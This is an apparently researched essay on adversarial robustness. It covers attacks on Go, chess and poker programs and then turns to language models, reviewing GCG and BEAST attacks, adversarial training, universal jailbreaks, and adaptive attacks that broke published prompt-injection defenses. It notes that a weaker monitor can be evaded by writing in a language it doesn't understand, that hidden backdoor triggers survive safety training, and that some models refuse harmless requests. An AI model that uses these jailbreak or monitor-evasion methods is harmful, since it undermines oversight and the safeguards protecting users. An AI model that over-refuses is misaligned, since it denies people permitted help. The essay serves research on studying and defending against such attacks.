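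The most serious problem is that KataGo learned little from each attack about how to stop the next. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. Some made this group very large and others made it tiny, while the last adversary settled on a small diamond. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks can stop nearly all of them, usually by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring is lost.

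Programs with different training also shared some weaknesses. The ninth adversary won 66% of its games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, although it had never played that network before. The adversary that had trained against the December network won only 5% of its games against the final version from the nine rounds. Training on many different attacks therefore gave some protection against an unfamiliar one, but it failed against an adversary that could adapt.

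### What the researchers propose

Because KataGo can learn to resist any fixed attack, Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make it fully robust. Their own training loop was too slow to produce that many. Several of its adversaries made little progress and never trained against a version of KataGo using more than 64 visits, so KataGo spent some rounds learning to resist weak attacks. The researchers want ways of finding failures that take less compute, such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs the signals inside a network instead of searching for whole games that make it fail.

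Wu's comments in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* give a reason to doubt that any collection would be large enough. The ring-shaped group may have a large eye, a small one or none. The group inside it may be dead, alive or unsettled, and the ring may be racing another group for liberties, trying to make eyes or doing both. These traits allow 27 combinations, before counting the ring's size, each group's liberties and any ko fights. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but self-play includes enough of them for the network to learn. Wu expects each adversary to find one or two of the many weaknesses and then stop exploring, because it already wins.

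If he is right, adding positions after each new attack could continue for a very long time. KataGo's developers have kept doing it anyway. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix particular blind spots and misjudged positions continued through 2025.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the victim while an adversary is still learning to beat it. All their attacks relied on playing a very large number of games against a frozen victim. An online service could notice a player who keeps losing in strange ways and then suddenly starts winning. This wouldn't protect a program like KataGo, which anyone can download and attack in private.

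The remaining proposal is to replace ordinary self-play with methods that train against many different strategies or aim directly for an equilibrium. A program trained this way might find the cyclic attack on its own and learn to resist it before anyone used it.

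## Evidence from other games and other training methods

The ring weakness carries over from KataGo to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but all three programs play Go and learned it through self-play. The weakness could therefore come from the game or from the training method. Evidence from programs that play other games or were trained in other ways could help distinguish between these explanations.

### A second attack on a Go program

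Around the time of the KataGo attack, Timbers and colleagues attacked two in-house copies of AlphaZero at DeepMind. They trained a best response against a frozen victim, and the attacker's search took the victim's replies from the victim's policy head, much as A-MCTS-S does. The victim searched normally, with 800 simulations per move. Each experiment used about 130 Google TPU chips and 100,000 learning steps, an eighth as many steps as the original AlphaZero.

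The two copies differed in how the value head learned. One won about 77% of their games against each other, a lead of 207 Elo points. Yet the best response won roughly 40% of its games against this stronger copy and 20% against the weaker one. A developer who chose between them by playing them against each other would have picked the more exploitable program.

The attack improved a lot when the team raised the victim's search in steps from 1 simulation to 800. Timbers and colleagues give the result only as "around 90%". Wang and colleagues read the same graph as showing a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. However, this victim may have been no better than a strong professional, so the result doesn't clearly show an attack on a superhuman program.

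It is also unclear how different the exploit was. Gleave and colleagues had called it distinct from their own, and one of them explained in the online discussion of their account that the final board shown in an earlier version of the DeepMind paper didn't look like the aftermath of a captured ring. A commenter pointed out that the same version described AlphaZero misjudging passes at the end of the game, which sounds a lot like the pass attack. If that is right, the DeepMind attack may have stopped at the first easy exploit before finding any that involved rings. The paper includes no full game records that could settle this. The result still shows that KataGo is not the only program with such problems, but it is weaker evidence that AlphaZero-style programs have many separate ones.

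### Inconsistent evaluations in chess

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested the superhuman chess program Leela Chess Zero without playing games against it. Nobody knows the correct evaluation of a difficult position, but some pairs of positions must have the same one. For example, if White and Black swap their entire setups and the turn switches too, the player to move has the same prospects as before. If a program gives the two positions different values, at least one value is wrong.

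They used four such checks. Besides swapping the players' setups, they rotated and reflected boards without pawns, where direction makes no difference. They also compared Leela's evaluation before and after a forced move (the only legal one), and before and after the move Leela recommended. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 corresponds to 25 percentage points of winning chances if you ignore draws.

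| Check | Positions tested | Difference above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players' setups swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The top row is not quite comparable with the others. Its positions are random rather than taken from real games, and it counts the largest difference among eight versions of each board, which gives Leela more chances to fail.

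More search helped, but slowly. With eight times as much, the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found a nearly straight line when they plotted the two on logarithmic scales, which means that

failures ∝ (positions searched)^(−a)

with *a* between log 3 / log 8 ≈ 0.53 and log 6.6 / log 8 ≈ 0.91. If the line continues, cutting failures to a tenth would take somewhere between 13 and 78 times as much search.

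Fluri and colleagues also found more of the serious failures by searching for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the boards that produced the largest differences. With 1,600 positions searched, random sampling found differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of boards, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.08% to 0.2%.

Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, also failed every type of check on some positions. This included a version that evaluates positions using rules written by human experts instead of a neural network, so self-play can't explain that version's failures.

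### Why an inconsistency is weaker evidence than a lost game

A wrong evaluation does not always lead to a wrong move. Leela might rate a position at 0.9 and its mirror image at 0.3 and still choose the best move in both. It also searches again on its next turn, when the danger may be easier to see. Some failures do affect play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. Its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero after the move.

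The experimenters also chose the positions, whereas a real opponent would have to reach them against a program that is trying to win. KataGo's adversary started from an empty board and had to reach such positions itself. Each game KataGo lost therefore shows the whole sequence of moves that led to the failure, including every move where KataGo could have avoided it.

These failures could still be harmful even though they are rare. Large rings are also rare in ordinary Go games, yet the cyclic adversary produced one in nearly every game it played. Training an adversary against Leela would test whether an opponent could steer it toward positions it plays badly.

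FAR AI's agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, called for such an attack in 2023. Nobody appears to have published a trained adversary that beats Leela Chess Zero in full games, or a failed attempt to train one, so the lack of a published success is not evidence that Leela would resist one.

The closest recent work again concerns single positions. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) used reinforcement learning to compose puzzles, including a set it describes as adversarial to chess engines. Stockfish often needs a long search to solve these, probably because the boards are crowded and offer many lines to examine. It hasn't lost a game because of them.

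### Why chess may be harder to exploit

Search may protect a chess program better than a Go program. A chess position has around 35 legal moves and a Go position often has more than 200, so search reaches much further ahead in chess with the same number of visits. Many chess blunders lose a piece or allow checkmate within a few moves, so search will find them even if the network is wrong. KataGo's fatal mistakes usually came several moves before the capture, and nothing on the board looked unusual until then.

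A Go player can also recover from a terrible start. The cyclic adversary can give away most of the board and still win with one capture. A chess player who plays that badly loses pieces and has little left to set a trap with.

Draws are another obstacle, because an attacker in chess may surprise the victim and win back some ground but still only draw. Tests that Timbers and colleagues ran against an opponent that moves at random give slight evidence of this difficulty. Their method got the maximum possible result in Go but only 90% of it in chess, presumably because it failed to force checkmate in some games.

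This evidence doesn't rule out an adversary for Leela, but it means a failed attack in chess would be hard to interpret, because the failure could be due to the game rather than the program's robustness.

### Was this already in the textbooks?

Game theorists had known about cycling in self-play for decades, so the attack on KataGo did not surprise some readers. One commenter on Gleave and colleagues' account called it "very unsurprising" that such an exploit was possible. The commenter had reason to expect this before the attack, having worked on a small project in 2018 that found a way to exploit AlphaZero in Connect Four.

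One of the KataGo team replied that opinions had been split before the project began. About half of the people who offered advice thought that finding such a vulnerability was extremely unlikely. The other half thought that vulnerabilities obviously existed and that demonstrating one was pointless. Both halves were usually very confident. (This is a recollection, and the researcher regretted not having done even an informal survey.)

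The objection is right that exploits can exist, but the theory shows only that self-play may fail to converge. It doesn't establish how much compute an attacker needs, whether the exploit still works against ten million visits of search, or whether a person can learn it. Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued in print that cycles should become rare among strong Go players. The researchers themselves were unsure. After they patched the pass attack, the next adversary made so little progress that they considered canceling its training. They let it continue partly because they had idle GPUs, and its win rate jumped a few days later.

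The commenter also granted that there is no good theory of which neural networks will have such exploits. Without one, people can call the result "unsurprising" afterward, but they could not have made a testable prediction of it beforehand. Another participant guessed that many people in 2015 would have expected attacks to work on image classifiers but not on vastly superhuman Go programs.

The objection weakens the wider conclusion more. If KataGo failed because of a known defect of self-play, then Go programs were fragile for a reason specific to them, and the hard-case argument is much weaker. It therefore matters whether better training methods remove the problem.

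### Training against a population

Population methods give a program many opponents instead of only its current or recent self. In policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, the experimenter repeats four steps:

1. Play all the policies collected so far against one another and record the results in a table.
2. Calculate an equilibrium of that table, which is a mixture of the policies that no single one of them can beat.
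3. Train a new policy as a best response to the mixture.
4. Add it to the collection.

In rock-paper-scissors, a collection that starts with rock gains paper, because paper beats rock. The equilibrium of those two is to play paper every time, so the next best response is scissors. Once the collection has all three, the equilibrium is to play each with equal probability, and the process ends because no response can beat that. Self-play would have returned to rock after scissors.

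The method needs a good best response in step 3, and in a large game it may need an enormous number of policies. In Go, training one good best response is as hard as attacking KataGo was.

League training, which DeepMind used for StarCraft II, is a less formal version. Main agents train to beat every agent in the league, including frozen copies of past players. Exploiters train only to beat a current main agent, and their wins expose weaknesses for it to fix. The nine rounds of attack and defense that Tseng and colleagues ran on KataGo resembled a small league with one exploiter at a time, and the final KataGo still lost to a new adversary.

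### Aiming for an equilibrium

Equilibrium methods also let a program play itself, but they change what it learns from the games. Counterfactual regret minimization, the standard method in poker, keeps a running total for every action at every decision point. This total, the regret R(*a*), is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing *a* there. The next round uses each action with probability

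P(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ over b of max(R(b), 0)

Suppose you play rock and lose to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better, so you next play paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. These probabilities keep changing, but in a two-player zero-sum game their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

DeepNash, DeepMind's program for Stratego, does something similar with a neural network. Its training penalizes moving too far from a reference policy, which damps the cycling until the policy settles. The resulting policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

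These methods work very well when they can cover the whole game. By 2015, researchers had used a form of regret minimization to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em. The no-limit version is far larger, with around 10^160 decision points. Programs for it have typically solved a simplified game that groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes. The resulting strategies can have large weaknesses in the full game.

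Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program built this way, has large weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues trained a best response that won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand against a reconstruction of it. An older attack designed specifically for poker had won as much as 4,020 thousandths per hand against the original by checking or calling until the third round of betting and then searching for good replies. Both losses are larger than the 750 thousandths per hand that a player would lose by folding every time.

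Both attackers had one advantage over a normal player, which was that they could consult Slumbot's strategy to work out which hidden cards it was likely to hold. They never saw the actual cards, and they made only legal bets. I think these attacks are the best evidence that the problem extends beyond Go and ordinary self-play, although poker's hidden cards make it a very different game.

### Tests from 2024 to 2026

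Zihan Ding's 2026 dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning*, includes a direct comparison of training methods in FightLadder, a 2024 platform for two-player fighting video games. Agents from league training and PSRO were less exploitable than those from simpler methods, but a newly trained exploiter still beat every policy. As with the simulated robots, limited skill could partly explain these losses, because the agents don't have KataGo's record against people.

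Other recent studies give the attacker powers that no player has. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a leading agent for simulated football. The search divides the field into 160 cells by the position of the ball, varies the starting situation in each cell, and keeps the situations where TiZero does worst compared with another policy. The result is a useful map of TiZero's mistakes, some of which involve the offside rule. But the attacker places the players and the ball, so the map has the same limitation as the chess positions.

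In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) let an attacker remove some of the victim's legal moves. In the largest poker game tested, a 40-card version of Leduc, the victim lost 0.09 per hand normally, 0.63 when moves were removed at random, and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose which moves to remove. Neural fictitious self-play, a method that aims for an equilibrium by averaging past behavior, did not prevent the damage. In ordinary Leduc, its result fell from −0.01 to −1.58, while a simpler learner's fell from 0.05 to −3.50.

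These losses are little evidence of exploitability in the usual sense. Deleting moves creates a different game, and even a perfect strategy for the original game is not guaranteed to do well in the new one. The smaller loss for fictitious self-play is also hard to interpret, because each victim faced an opponent trained by the same method as the victim.

A more informative experiment would be to train a Go program with a league or PSRO until it was clearly superhuman, then attack it with a new adversary limited to legal moves. Nobody appears to have published one, likely because of the compute required. Every exploiter in the league could need as much as a full attack on KataGo.

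## From Go to scaling trends in language model robustness

Most of the Go experiments attacked one program at a time, so they couldn't show how robustness changes as systems grow. Language models suit that question better because developers release families of models that differ mainly in size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, final version 2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked and defended models spanning three orders of magnitude in size to find out whether attackers or defenders gain more when both get more compute. Co-authors Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave had also worked on the Go project.

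### What the project took from Go

The paper barely mentions Go. The link is clearer in FAR AI's 2023 agenda, which called for scaling laws for robustness partly because of the KataGo results. Howe started the language model project three months later. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early report on the project, cites attacks on superhuman systems as a reason to doubt that better models will automatically be robust. It also repeats the worry that a model in training will exploit the reward model that scores it.

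The methods also resemble those of the Go work, but most were already common elsewhere. Researchers had been using compute to predict language model performance since at least 2020, and adversarial training was a standard defense for neural networks.

Both projects also preferred outcomes that nobody could dispute. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the early results, Gleave (2024) said that by using classification, the team didn't have to debate whether a response was harmful. They only had to check whether the model was right before the attack and wrong after it.

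| | Go | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack | Wins the game | Turns a correct label into a wrong one |
| Attacker's access | The network's output for any position | The output and, in the main attack, the weights |
| What the attacker's compute buys | A strategy that works in game after game | One string of text for one input |
| Defense | Rounds of training against new adversaries | Rounds of training on newly attacked examples |

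### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues used ten models from the Pythia family, all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens (word fragments). They replaced the part of each model that produces text with one that picks between two labels. The resulting classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are far more capable than Pythia but whose developer did not release the training data.

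The team then trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of its task. The accuracies below are the lowest that the smallest and largest Pythia models reached before any attack.

| Task | Question | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this movie review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Do these two passwords match? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
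| WordLength | Which of these words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | In which conversation is the assistant more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | In which conversation is the assistant more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |

In the seventh task, StrongREJECT, Qwen2.5 models should refuse harmful requests. No program can reliably recognize a refusal, so another language model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. The smallest Qwen2.5 model passed only 56% of these tests before any attack, compared with 98% for the largest. The other reason for using classifiers is that even a tiny model can recognize spam, so the team could compare models of very different sizes.

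The attack success rate counts only examples that the model got right beforehand:

attack success rate = (right before the attack, wrong after it) / (right before the attack)

This excludes ordinary mistakes from the measure more cleanly than the experiments with simulated robots could. It works less well for Helpful and Harmless. A classifier that is right 60% of the time on a two-way choice is probably guessing on many examples, so it isn't hard to change some of its correct answers.

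All three attacks add a short, usually meaningless string to the input. In PasswordMatch, for example, the attacker adds gibberish after the user's password, even though the prompt tells the model to ignore anything there. RandomToken tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's weights to find promising changes to the string, one token at a time. BEAST builds a string token by token without using the weights. The added text must not change the correct answer. Two of the tasks are designed so that it can't, and the team checked samples from the others by hand.

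### Size without a defense

There was some reason to expect larger models to be more robust, because deeper image classifiers had resisted attacks better even when their accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed.

Larger language models were only sometimes more robust. On IMDB, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no visible difference on WordLength. The larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on Harmless but not on Spam.

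This is partly due to chance. In their early report, Howe and colleagues found that random differences in training could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than making it ten times larger. Pythia's developers had trained each size only once, so Howe's team compared versions saved during the last 3% of pretraining. These versions should have been nearly identical, yet their robustness varied a lot.

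The trend was more consistent for refusals, where each larger Qwen2.5 model resisted GCG better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models had already gone through safety training. Size may therefore help mainly because larger models learn more from a defense.

### More compute for the attacker

Attackers got much more predictable results from extra compute. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the compute spent on the attack, the measurements roughly follow

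ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b × κ^a

where *a* and *b* depend on the model, the task and the attack. The left side is the odds of success. Suppose *a* is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. Four times as much compute then doubles the odds, which raises a success rate of 10% to 18%, or one of 50% to 67%.

A larger value of *a* means the attacker gains more from extra compute. On most tasks, larger Pythia models had smaller values of *a* against GCG, so attackers gained less. Size hardly mattered on PasswordMatch and WordLength, and larger models did worse against BEAST on Spam.

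For these comparisons, Howe and colleagues divided the attack's compute by the compute used to pretrain the model. Each step of an attack runs the model, so the same number of steps takes about ten times as much compute on a model ten times larger. Without the adjustment, large models would look robust simply because they take more compute to run.

### Training on attacks

In each round of the defense, the team attacks examples from the training set, adds 200 of the results to a growing pool, and trains the model on 1,000 examples. These are a mixture of clean examples and attacked ones from the pool, favoring attacks that are recent or that still fool the model. The number of GCG steps per example starts at 8 and rises to as many as 64 by the end, because weak attacks soon stop working.

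The smallest Pythia model went through 60 rounds and the largest through 5, which kept total compute roughly similar. The team trained Qwen2.5 models this way only up to 7 billion parameters.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further training cut it to below 5% for models of every size. On the Spam task, a GCG attack using a millionth of a model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

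Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to become as robust as smaller ones. They still needed more compute in total because each round used more. The early report suggests the extra compute can be worthwhile if people write the attacks by hand, because examples may then be scarcer than compute.

These defenses look far more successful than the nine rounds of training in Go, after which KataGo still lost to a new adversary, but the language models faced an easier test. The team reran GCG on each defended model, which let the attack adapt to the defense, but only by finding new strings to put in the same place. A Go adversary could instead invent a new way to play.

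### Attacks in a different place

Howe and colleagues took models trained on adversarial strings at the end of the input and tested them on a less familiar attack, which inserted GCG strings 90% of the way through the input. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size was reliably robust when the string came at the beginning, though the team ran that version with only one random seed because it took much more compute.

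Training against one attack method also protected models against a weaker one. Models of all sizes trained against GCG resisted BEAST well. Training on random strings gave much less protection against GCG.

The team's conclusions about this last case changed. The early report covered models of up to about 1 billion parameters and found that only the larger ones learned something from random strings that helped against GCG. It suggested that they had learned a general idea, such as ignoring strange text at the end. The final paper tested larger models and stronger attacks and found that small models gained more. The success rate of attacks against them fell from above 95% to below 75%, and the team suspects that they had learned a simple rule that large models did not need. The two results came from different tests, so both may be right, but a trend across model sizes can depend on how hard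 the attacker tries.

### The offense-defense slope

To compare attack and defense directly, the team measured how much compute GCG needed to reach a 2% success rate against models at different stages of adversarial training. They plotted this against the compute used for defense, on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defense compute doubles the compute needed for an attack. The slope was below 1 for every model size.

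Suppose the slope is 0.6, a number chosen only for illustration. Then

A = c × D^0.6

where A is the attack compute needed, D is the defense compute and *c* is a constant for that model. Doubling D multiplies A by 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5.

| Defense compute | Attack compute needed with a slope of 0.6 | With a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 4 times | 10 times |
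| 100 times | 16 times | 100 times |

If both sides double their compute, the attacker has 2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.3 times as much as it needs for a 2% success rate, so its success rate rises above 2%. To double the compute the attacker needs, the defender would have to use 2^(1/0.6) ≈ 3.2 times as much as before. When a model was given strings in a new position, the compute the attacker needed grew even more slowly as the defender's increased.

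The defender uses compute once to protect the model on every input, while the attacker's compute is measured for a single input. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker would have to try about 50 emails to get one past the filter. The graph therefore doesn't show which side uses more compute overall, since that depends on how many emails attackers send. In Go, the attacker used compute once to find a reusable strategy, and the attacks took far more compute than the defenses. Gleave said in his talk that defending these classifiers, by contrast, took orders of magnitude more compute than attacking them.

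Gleave also said that doubling the compute for adversarial training doubled the compute an attacker needed, which would be a slope of 1. The final paper reported a slope below 1, so small differences in the experiments or analysis may be enough to change the estimate.

### Why larger models might favor defenders

Every slope favored attackers, but the lines for larger models were higher and further to the left. At a given level of defense compute, a larger model therefore took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this continues, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending.

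An attack takes more compute than defense when *c* × D^0.6 > D, or *c* > D^0.4. Suppose a developer always uses the same share of pretraining compute for defense. In a family like Pythia, where every model is trained on the same amount of text, pretraining compute is proportional to the number of parameters N, so *c* would have to grow faster than N^0.4 for attack compute to rise relative to defense compute. If *c* grew only as N^0.3, the lines would keep rising with size, but attacks would need less compute relative to defense. Developers usually train larger models on more text. If text grows in proportion to size, pretraining compute grows as N^2, and *c* would have to grow faster than N^0.8.

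Nobody has measured whether *c* grows that fast beyond 12 billion parameters, and leading models are probably far larger. The trend would also have to hold for attacks the defender hasn't trained on. In his talk, Gleave was less hopeful and said size barely changed the balance, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed the project's public data with a method registered in advance. For eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, he estimated how much defense compute it took to bring GCG's success rate on Spam down to 10%. The answer grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. As a share of pretraining compute, the cost fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. (The exponent matches the slope used above only by coincidence. It describes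 how defense costs grow with model size, while the slope describes how attack costs grow with defense.)

This supports the hope for defenders, at least at these sizes. Canale's test always used 128 steps of GCG, which took about ten times as much compute on a model ten times larger, while the defense needed to withstand them took only 10^0.60 ≈ 4 times as much. However, small models had trained for more rounds against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which may have inflated the compute they used and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but four sizes were too few to settle the question. Their exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

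The result also depends on the defender knowing the attack. When the models trained only on random strings, GCG's success rate did not fall to 10% at any model size, so Canale could not calculate an exponent. In a separate pilot, he trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to misbehave when they saw a hidden trigger. If the trainer knew the trigger, at most 256 examples removed the behavior, but the behavior survived general safety training in four of the five models. KataGo's defenders had the same trouble with attacks they hadn't seen.

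### Cheap attacks and repeated attempts

Measuring robustness by an attacker's compute works best when attacks need a lot of it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models were much better protected against GCG, but nearly as vulnerable as the smallest to JailBroken, an attack that needs little compute. Go has an attack that needs even less, because a person who has learned the cyclic strategy can use it without a computer.

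Attackers can also try repeatedly. Several studies have found that the average failure rate of repeated attacks falls as a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts it by about the same factor. This is surprising at first because, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the power law to differences between prompts. As a simple example, suppose the values of *p* for different prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

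∫ from 0 to 1 of (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

so it is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. Easy prompts fall quickly, and the average increasingly depends on prompts that almost never succeed.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that real attacks follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the failure rate starts to fall exponentially after many attempts, and this paper suggests that this happens because the set of prompts is limited. After enough attempts, the average failure rate depends almost entirely on the hardest prompt in the set. A forecast from a hundred attempts to many thousands therefore relies on very hard prompts, and a small test provides little information about them.

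The defender can also use more compute while the model is answering, much as KataGo can search more positions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this could greatly improve robustness if training had already enabled the model to apply its security rules to unfamiliar attacks. Better results on ordinary inputs did not guarantee better results under attack. This fits the Go results, where search helped KataGo much more against some attacks than others.

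### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured the attacker's ability instead of its compute. They had language models try to talk other models into answering harmful requests, using four attack methods that imitate human persuasion. They removed the safety training from 22 open models to use them as attackers, then tested more than 600 pairings with 29 targets. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts per request.

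More capable models were better at attacking and harder to attack. The researchers measured capability by the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For an attacker with score *s* and a target with score *t*, they define the gap as

δ = log(s / (1 − s)) − log(t / (1 − t))

and their median curve for the best attack's success rate ρ is

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

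The curve predicts a 31% success rate when attacker and target have equal scores. The researchers assume that a human attacker would score 89.8%, which gives a predicted success rate of 64% against a target that scores 80%, but only 11% against one that scores 95%. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 models also came close to the results for leading closed models left out of the fit.

Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their scores predicted, possibly because some of them refused even harmless requests and one had apparently gone through adversarial training. Safety training can therefore matter a lot, but the study had no direct measure of it because developers rarely publish how much they spend on it.

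The cyclic adversary plays like a beginner but beats KataGo, which makes it an exception to the general idea that strong targets are safe from weak attackers. It had trained against that one program for millions of moves, whereas Panfilov and colleagues' attackers had only a few attempts and no training against their target. The researchers acknowledge that their curve may not hold if training can turn a weak model into a strong attacker. They note that models trained to attack one target often do poorly against newer ones, as the cyclic adversary did against other Go programs. Human attackers can also learn an exploit on one request and reuse it on the next, an advantage the experiment left out.

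## Which Go findings recur in large language models

The Go experiments suggest four predictions about language models. Tests of large models from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with them.

| Result in Go | Prediction for language models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo was superhuman but lost to an adversary that plays like a beginner | Greater capability alone does not make a model robust | Agrees |
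| Each defense stopped the original adversary but lost to a new one | Defenses that stop known attacks fail against adaptive ones | Agrees for published defenses, mixed for the best-protected models |
| With ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of its games | More computation at answer time helps but is not enough | Agrees, though extra computation can also backfire |
| After nine rounds of defense, a new adversary made little progress against deep search | Determined defense raises the attacker's cost | Agrees, more clearly than in Go |

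A finding that recurs in both Go AIs and language models doesn't necessarily have the same cause in both. KataGo fails because it misjudges certain groups of stones, which is a different problem from a language model giving dangerous advice.

The first two predictions also predate the Go work, so someone could have made them without knowing about KataGo. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses for image classifiers, including defenses published at top conferences. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) quote Nicholas Carlini's summary of the field, which "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

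### Capability without robustness

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well the models resisted attacks from a public competition. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), so capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) notes that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but he attributes the large improvements to targeted investment by developers.

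AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack. Some developers use a second, weaker model to monitor conversations. If the main model understands a language or code that the monitor doesn't, an attacker can write in that language or code to get past the monitor.

A July 2026 comparison by FAR AI also found large differences between leading models' safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four developers for universal jailbreaks, reusable ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

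They also compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in the older model and none in the newer one. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more. General improvement would probably have helped in every area, so this looks more like a targeted fix for biological requests.

Age and size don't predict robustness well either. In the automated tests of *aiXamine* (2026), Gemini 3 scored 70.4 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, while the much older Claude 3.5 scored 70.5. Two open Qwen3.5 models scored above 99, higher than every model tested through its developer's online interface. The Qwen model with 27 billion parameters did as well as the one with 122 billion.

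The evidence agrees with the prediction, but greater capability may still make models somewhat harder to attack. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were clearly harder for other language models to attack. The trend is much weaker in AISI's data, which may be because the attackers were human.

### Known attacks and adaptive ones

Nasr and colleagues ran the most direct test of the second prediction. They attacked 12 published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others are meant to stop prompt injections, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that a model working for another person will follow them.

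For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it. Their automated attacks try an input, score the result, and use the score to choose the next input.

| Type of defense | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
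| A separate filter that looks for attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, and the attack got past the other every time |

The defenses had looked much stronger against known attacks. One training-based defense let through only 2% of them, but an adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. For two prompting defenses, the success rate of known attacks was as low as 1%. This gap between known and adaptive attacks closely resembles the gap between KataGo's results against the original adversary and against its successors.

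The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together broke every defense, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison favors the humans because it sets the best of hundreds of people against one algorithm. Even so, the result differs from Go, where an algorithm discovered the cyclic attack and people learned it afterward. In this respect, Go is more like image classification, where simple algorithms also break classifiers far better than people do.

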